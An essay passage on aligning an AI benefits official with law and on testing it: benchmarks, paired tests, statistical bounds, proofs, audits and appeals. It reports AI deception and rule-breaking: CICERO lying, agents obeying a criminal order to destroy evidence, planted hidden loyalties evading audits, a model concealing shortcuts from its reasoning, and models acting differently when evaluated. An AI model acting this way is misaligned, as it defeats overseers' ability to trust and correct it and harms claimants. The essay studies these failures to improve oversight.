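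Somebody must interpret the law to find out whom it designates, but this is often easy. Caseworkers, ministers and claimants' lawyers can all accept that the appeal court binds the office while disagreeing about how to read statutes. A bigger problem is that the court will never have ruled on most questions.

The benefits model should then predict which reading of the norm the court would adopt, without considering which party the court would like. A model that perfectly predicted the court's decisions would fit the definition of law that Boeglin cites from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact", but it would also reproduce the court's faults. If it learned to predict the judges in the war-crimes experiment, for example, it would learn to respond to sympathy. If the benefits model cannot tell which reading the court would adopt, it should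 pass the question to whichever official has the authority to settle it for now, and the office should publish the answer.

Such an alignment is not neutral, because anyone who thinks the court misreads the statute will think the model does too. But that person would have the same complaint about a human caseworker and could take it to the same court.

### The argument for uniform application

Kazeev and Phan argue that developers should not align AI with people's revealed preferences, because these often sustain practices that the same people want to escape. They propose instead that developers make competence the objective and treat accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as fixed constraints that no gain in competence can outweigh. A system that cannot help without breaking a constraint can decline.

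- P1: In many places people get jobs and public services through bribes and personal connections.
- P2: An AI trained to satisfy people there would help them do this, which would keep the practice going.
- P3: Uniform application is a target that does not depend on local preferences, because observers can assess how predictably and impersonally officials apply rules without judging what the rules say.
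- Conclusion: Developers should train AI to respect uniform rules even where breaking them is normal.

For P1, Kazeev and Phan cite the World Values Survey, in which about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said people commonly get jobs through connections. In an EU survey, 68% of respondents agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. These figures measure what people think happens, which may differ from what they want. Better evidence of their preferences is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe on duty is never justifiable.

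P2 is plausible. If developers trained a benefits model on the approval of staff and claimants in such a place, the model might learn to excuse the manager's cousin. Kazeev and Phan support P2 with research on sycophancy and on how values and institutions reinforce each other, but they cite no test of a model in an office like this.

P3 is the weakest premise when the AI is itself an official, because an observer who ignores what a rule says cannot tell whether the official is applying the right one. For example, the model that denied all 5,000 hospital patients their excuse was entirely predictable and treated them all alike. Requiring uniformity would not rule out that error, though Kazeev and Phan's separate requirement of competence might.

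They also consider the objection that their floor is really a Western preference. They grant that the choice of benchmarks belongs to a tradition, but reply that each benchmark measures something other than what a population prefers. This reply works for predictability, but less well for impersonality. An office that gives parents extra time to report is impersonal if the law treats having children as relevant, and partial if it does not, so the observer has to look at the content of the law after all.

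Kazeev and Phan wrote about AI in general, and they mainly ask that it not fabricate evidence, arrange bribes or help people evade the courts. Their argument supports that well. But they also accept that, for a system to remain in use, its standard of integrity may have to be only somewhat higher than that of the society around it. This concession would cause trouble in an AI official, because a benefits model built this way could tolerate more favouritism in one country than in another.

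The other concession concerns laws that require a system to omit information, such as the EU's "right to be forgotten", which lets people have some search results about them removed. Kazeev and Phan recommend the narrowest reading the law allows, together with disclosure. A company may reasonably read its own duties narrowly, but an official who always read this law narrowly would side against the people asking for removal in every close dispute. That would be the kind of selective enforcement that Kazeev and Phan oppose.

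They say that their floor requires predictable rules, not blind obedience to every statute. But the bad law they discuss most closely compels false statements, and they conclude that developers must obey it or leave the market. This gives little guidance to an official who has to apply a cruel law truthfully.

### Taking alignment methods from law

Boeglin wants developers to use law as a "coach" that supplies methods, as well as an "umpire" that calls a foul when a system breaks a rule. Lawyers have spent centuries working out such methods for one person to act properly for another. In Boeglin's opening example, a user asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500 motor race, when the highest-rated hotel with a vacancy charges $1,000. Agency law already covers whom an agent serves (the user, not a developer who might earn a commission), how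 to read a request in light of its apparent purpose, and when to check with the user before acting.

Boeglin argues that law is a better source of such methods than any theory of ethics. In a democracy, law has a stronger claim to legitimacy, and courts have tested it on real disputes. AI can also learn it more easily, because there are many decided cases to learn from and lawyers agree about what is legal more than people agree about what is ethical. As evidence of agreement among lawyers, Boeglin cites a rate of over 90% at which US appeals courts affirm trial court decisions. That rate probably overstates the agreement, since appeals courts defer to trial judges on many questions and can affirm a decision they would not have made themselves.

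One objection is that law is flawed. Boeglin replies that people should then reform it for everyone, not only for AI. Another objection is that nobody can comply with hundreds of thousands of provisions. He answers that AI could focus on laws that carry meaningful sanctions and that the authorities regularly enforce. Where the law leaves an ethical question open, the AI could often defer to the person it acts for.

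These replies suit a personal assistant better than an AI official. Boeglin limits his argument to an AI system's own conduct and sets aside disputes whose outcomes bind other people, which such an official would decide. An official also helps determine which laws the state regularly enforces, so a model that concentrated on those laws would keep neglecting whatever its office had neglected before.

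Loyalty is a poor fit too. A loyal agent puts the principal's interests first, within the law. A model loyal to the benefits office might treat the claimant as the other side in a negotiation, although she is entitled to a fair decision.

Boeglin also suggests that an AI could treat a fixed limit in criminal law as a sign of a wider moral norm, and hold itself to that norm. This may be sensible restraint in an assistant. But an official who inferred from "within ten days" that claimants ought to report as soon as they can, and penalised a report on day eight, would be inventing an offence.

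Results can also depend on which branch of law a designer borrows from. Contract law has a canon of reading an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. Applied to "excess benefit", it would give the smaller sum, $100, whether or not the law on benefits contains such a canon. Boeglin's approach can account for this, because he makes an agent's duties depend on the relationship. Designers of an AI official should therefore start from the law that governs officials.

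An idea from private law could help in training such a system. Meta trained an AI called CICERO to play the strategy game *Diplomacy* honestly, but it lied and broke its agreements on the way to winning. Boeglin suggests giving no reward for a win achieved by deception, much as courts make wrongdoers give up their gains. Suppose developers reward a benefits model with one point for every dollar it recovers, and reviewers catch one unlawful demand in ten. If developers only take back the 200 points when an unlawful $200 demand is caught, the model still gains 180 points per such demand on average. A penalty of 2,000 points would instead reduce the average gain to zero. One economic argument for punitive damages uses similar reasoning.

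Even then, training would favour a demand that had a 90% chance of being unlawful, because it would still earn 20 points on average. Raising the penalty to 4,000 points would make demands unprofitable once their chance of being unlawful exceeded 50%. Kazeev and Phan would reject this kind of trade-off and make lawfulness a constraint, but a constraint would also be hard to teach if trainers caught only one breach in ten. Kolt and colleagues raise the possibility, taken from Hart, that a system might accept the law as a standard for its own conduct instead of following it only to avoid a penalty. They offer no training method for this, and a system that only avoided penalties could behave in the same way while detection was likely.

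## Testing whether a system applies the law faithfully

Kolt warns that even if researchers could measure whether an AI agent sees itself as bound by the law or merely complies with it, agents tend to game measurements by finding shortcuts. An office can still learn a lot about the decisions themselves if it knows what each kind of test leaves out.

### Benchmarks with expert answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with answers that experts agreed on beforehand. The office could have benefits lawyers decide 500 late-report files, and then count how often the model's decisions match theirs. This works well for the ten-day limit but less well for "good cause", where the law may permit several answers and the lawyers record only one.

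Lawfare's *Proceedings* of the workshop on law-following AI list five things to check in a benchmark: whether its cases resemble real ones, how subjective the answers are, whether they stay correct over time, whether the problems could leak into training data, and whether a system could score well by some trick. An appeal ruling on hospital stays would make part of the office's answer key outdated. Leakage is harder to manage because publishing the files lets claimants' lawyers check the answers but also lets developers train on them.

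The *Proceedings* also list seven qualities to evaluate: accuracy, robustness to hostile or altered inputs, factuality, comprehensiveness, fairness, understandability, and transparency about how developers built the system and how it reached its output. A letter that demands the right sum but cites a nonexistent regulation is accurate and fails on factuality. Testers can evaluate a model alone, inside a larger system, or together with a person using it. If caseworkers sign the model's notes, the office should test the caseworkers and the model together, since people may approve bad notes or overrule good ones.

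Several recent benchmarks measure whether agents obey the law while doing a job, not whether they can apply it to somebody else. The results depend heavily on the instructions. *ScrapeBench* (2026) had agents collect data from websites that prohibit automated collection, and agents given neutral instructions complied less than 5% of the time. In *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), explicit instructions to respect copyright greatly reduced violations by every family of models. People who received no such instruction chose copyrighted works about as often as the proprietary models did, but people told to comply did better than any model.

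*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for companies. Financial incentives, managers' demands and pressure from employees each caused large compliance failures, even when the model's instructions included the rule. Stating the penalty could make violations more likely, because it turned the duty into a cost-benefit calculation. General benchmark scores did not predict which models would comply. The benefits office should therefore test its model with the instructions it will use in practice, and include some files in which a manager mentions the savings target.

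A program can score a test that is narrow enough. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gives agents innocent requests and checks whether the settings they choose in a software tool would break EU law. This removes the scorer's judgement but mostly restricts the test to fixed options and single steps. In the worst category, agents used the necessary tool in only about 30% of trials, and the researchers had to discard the rest. A benefits model could likewise look lawful while leaving 70% of its files undecided, so the office should count those files too.

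### Changing one fact

In a paired test, the tester makes two copies of a file that differ only in a fact the law excludes from consideration, then checks whether the decision changes. The tester doesn't need to know the correct decision. This is close to a direct test of whether the system's decisions meet the definition of an undistorted pattern.

Suppose the office takes 1,000 closed files like that of the claimant who spent a week in hospital. In one copy of each file the hospital letter comes from a private clinic, and in the other the same letter comes from a public hospital. The model decides each copy in a fresh session, with these results:

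| | Public letter: excused | Public letter: not excused |
|---|---|---|
| **Private letter: excused** | 520 | 65 |
| **Private letter: not excused** | 15 | 400 |

The model excuses 58.5% of claimants with a private letter and 53.5% with a public one. The evidence that the letterhead matters comes from the 80 pairs where the decisions differ, 65 of which favour the private letter. If the letterhead had no effect, about 40 would favour each kind of letter, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven less than once in a million tests.

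Some of the 80 pairs differ only because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The office can measure this by running two identical copies of each file. If 15 decisions change in each direction, chance explains about 30 of the 80 pairs and the letterhead explains the other 50. For the same reason, the office would have to run both versions of the claimant's own file many times, not just once, to find out whether the letterhead affected her.

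A model that refuses everybody passes this test, so the office also needs pairs that differ in a relevant fact. For example, moving the report from day fifty to day nine should change the result. The excluded fact must also be irrelevant. If some private clinics sell letters to healthy people, an official may have good reason to examine letters from private clinics more closely.

Paired tests find only the effects that testers think to look for. Lawfare's *Proceedings* suggest one that testers might miss: an agent that has learned that men commit more violent crime might refuse a man's request but accept the same request from a woman. Testing every combination of facts is impractical, since thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways.

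### Panels of officials

Human panels show how much room the law leaves for different decisions in practice. If five officials each decide the same 300 files at 20 minutes a file, the work takes 500 hours. They should not see the model's decisions, which might influence them. Reviewers should begin with the files where all five officials agree with each other but not with the model.

When the officials disagree about a file, it is hard to fault the model's decision on it, but the model's decisions across many such files can still be informative. Suppose the officials disagree on 100 files, and half of their decisions on those files excuse the claimant. If the model excuses only ten of the 100 claimants, it almost always gives the same answer to a question that divides the officials, and someone with authority over the office should decide whether to accept that.

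Members of a panel can also make the same mistake. Lawfare's *Proceedings* describes a study in which models judged carelessness much as human jurors do. Both gave more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness, although most scholars favour the opposite. A system that often agrees with people may therefore share their biases.

Some scholars think human performance is too low a standard. Under one proposal in the *Proceedings*, an AI would count as unreasonable if it caused injury at a higher rate than the combined rate for all people and AI systems doing the same work. This test would stop working in a benefits office once the model decided every file, because the combined rate would then be the model's own. The office would need to keep sending some files to people.

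### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tester draws 30,000 files at random from those the office receives and finds no wrong decisions. If the model errs with probability p on each file, independently, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/30,000 = 1/10,000.

If a model makes no errors in a test of about 30,000 cases, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000, because a model with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. An office that decides 100,000 late-report cases a year could still expect up to about ten wrong decisions a year.

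The limit is weaker for smaller groups. If hospital patients make up 5% of the files, the sample contains about 1,500 of them, and the same calculation shows only that the failure rate for patients is below about 1 in 500. The office can lower this limit by testing extra hospital files.

Random testing often misses rare or triggered behaviour. Suppose the model always decides wrongly when a file has a feature found in one case in 100,000. A random sample of 30,000 files will contain no such file about 74% of the time. If the trigger is a date next year, no sample of this year's files will contain it. Random testing also depends on the tester recognising every wrong decision and on the model behaving the same way outside the test.

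Passing a small test is weak evidence that a system follows the law. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive orders an AI agent to destroy evidence of crimes. Claude Sonnet 4 refused in all ten runs, but its failure rate could still be as high as 26%, and that bound applies only to this scenario. Failures are more informative. Amazon's Nova 2 obeyed every time, and even one such run would have shown that the model can follow a criminal order.

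### Proofs about coded rules

A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input to a program, including files that nobody thought to sample. For the benefit norm, a proof could establish that the program never demands money when the report arrives within ten days, whatever the dates. That would include a pay rise on 29 February, which a sample of files from 2026 would miss because 2026 is not a leap year.

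A proof compares a program with a formal specification, which somebody has to write correctly. If Robodebt's specification had called for income averaging, a proof could still have certified the program.

Nobody has a formal specification of "good cause", so a proof cannot establish that a language model applies it correctly. But the office can prove properties of the ordinary code around the model. It could prove that no letter demands more than the calculated overpayment, whatever the model writes, so a model could not add a $20 handling charge.

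### Audits for hidden objectives

Ordinary cases may never reveal a secret loyalty, so auditors look for one directly. In an essay on the subject for the Foundation for American Innovation, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Auditors found the goal only when they had the model's weights and training data. A team that could only question the model failed to find it, and most outside auditors have no more access than that.

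Questioning can also produce false alarms. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) studied models trained to favour one actor under a private condition. Human reviewers confirmed the behaviour in 8 of 20 outputs from the smallest trained model. But models without this training also gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts, and the one of the same size did so 70% of the time. Without such a model for comparison, an auditor could easily have mistaken these answers for evidence of secret loyalty.

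*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a model with no planted behaviour still invents a goal if its instructions claim it has one. The invented goals tend to be generic and to change between answers, which helps auditors discount them. But many planted behaviours appear only in certain tasks and cannot show up in answers to audit questions. To find a loyalty to a minister's relatives, for example, auditors might have to give the model files about those relatives.

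Researchers can measure how good an audit method is by planting secrets in models and checking whether the method finds them. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to conceal a keyword, a hidden instruction or the user's gender, then tried to extract the secret by questioning the models and examining their internal states. *AuditBench* (2026) compares audit techniques on models with known hidden behaviours. These tests help an office interpret an audit that finds nothing. Suppose the office thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden loyalty, and its auditors find 60% of planted loyalties without raising false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the chance is still about 4%. A real loyalty may be harder to find than the planted ones, which would make the chance higher.

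### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

A model can rely on an excluded fact without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so reading the reasoning can fail as a test, although it would be much easier. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

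Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

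If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 at the end. Anyone who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have reported an improvement, because those fell from 888 to about 801, while the silent ones rose from 112 to about 459.

This was a small run that did not involve law or contribute to any production model, but a benefits office could make the same mistake. If trainers penalise its model for writing that a claimant's letter is badly spelled, the model may stop mentioning the spelling but still count it against her.

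Lawfare's *Proceedings* describe argument graphs, which set out each step from the facts to a legal conclusion so that a reviewer can check it. Even if the argument is valid, something else may have caused the system's decision.

The office can test a stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. Suppose the letter gives the claimant's six-week delay after leaving hospital as the reason she lost. The office reruns her file several times with a one-week delay, then several times with the original delay and corrected spelling. If she keeps losing with the shorter delay but wins with the corrected spelling, the letter gave the wrong reason. Anthropic investigates misbehaviour in a similar way, treating a model's written reasoning cautiously and checking how changes to a run affect what the model does.

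### Compliance only under test

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns that law-following agents could show "performative compliance", obeying the law during evaluation and breaking it once oversight weakens. She cites a study of 25 models in which five, including Claude 3 Opus, treated harmful requests differently depending on whether the model appeared to be under evaluation or in real use. The other 20 showed no measurable gap, and the study did not concern legal decisions. But it shows that a model can behave differently under evaluation, so a single test before launch is inadequate.

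Hernandez Delgado therefore wants testers to repeat evaluations whenever a system's training, tools or setting changes. Her proposed benchmark would measure whether a model refuses unlawful requests, gives sound legal reasons, holds its position over a long conversation and still accepts lawful requests. Existing results are encouraging for blatant cases. In one study she cites, most of eight models refused more than 90% of 322 requests to violate the laws of war.

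A model may still recognise a more varied benchmark as a test. OpenAI found that some models reasoned about their situation so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment evaluation. A model may also recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the testers reward obedience to every instruction. It could then behave worse in the test than in real use.

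The office can avoid much of this problem by checking decisions that the model has already made. Suppose officials pick 2,000 decided hospital files at random and decide each one again. The model could not have handled those files differently from the rest, because nobody had chosen them yet. If it accepted 96% of hospital letters in an announced test but only 90% in a similar set of real files, the office should investigate, since chance would rarely produce a gap of more than two points. The selection has to be random, because if auditors always chose debts above $1,000, a model could learn to apply the law properly only to those.

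### An evaluator outside the executive branch

An agency that likes its model's decisions has little reason to test them for faults. Dillingham and colleagues propose that the US Congress create an independent technical team, either inside an existing congressional agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment. The team would have legal authority to test the models that government uses, and would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. The executive branch also evaluates models, but its evaluations are classified.

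Dillingham and colleagues think AI companies might welcome the arrangement, because a company under pressure to plant a loyalty could reply that outside evaluators would find it. At present that reply would be partly a bluff, because audits that rely on questioning alone have often failed. Authority to test a model also doesn't by itself give evaluators access to its weights and training data, so the statute would have to grant both.

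The interim proposal, until Congress acts, is for independent researchers to audit the commercial models that many officials already use. This has the same weakness, because such researchers can usually only query a model, and an agency may use a specialised version that the public never sees.

A congressional majority from the president's party may not want an embarrassing report. Letting the minority party order tests and requiring the results to be published would reduce that risk. The team should also see the agency's instructions and decision records, which might reveal favouritism that involved no hidden training. With that access, the proposal would be a clear improvement on leaving the executive branch to test for loyalty to itself. It would improve the evaluators' incentives more than their ability to find a well-hidden loyalty.

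### What appeals reveal and whom they miss

Unlike the other tests, an appeal can provide a decision on a real case by a body with authority to say what the norm means. The claimant also has a strong reason to look for mistakes, and may notice one that no tester imagined. If she wins, the office can search all its other files for the same error.

The number of successful appeals is a poor guide to the number of errors. Michigan eventually reversed fraud findings against about 44,000 people who had never appealed. If a model makes mistakes in the cases of 5,000 hospital patients, and 2% of them appeal and win, there will be only 100 successful appeals.

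Appeals can also mislead the office about whom its errors affect. Suppose the model makes errors in the cases of 1,000 people who write fluently and 4,000 who do not. If 10% of the fluent writers appeal and 2% of the others do, the office receives 100 appeals from fluent writers and 80 from the rest. It might conclude that fluent writers fare worse, although the other group suffered four times as many errors.

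Some distortions produce no appeals. A claimant whose debt the model wrongly cancels will not complain, and nobody can appeal if the office never opened a file. When each decision is lawful but the overall pattern is distorted, individual claimants may have no ground of appeal.

The office could send the appeal body a random sample of decisions that nobody had challenged, including those that favoured the claimant. If 5% of these decisions were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 errors. The sample would omit cases that the office never opened, so the office would have to sample those separately, starting from the reports it received and ignored.
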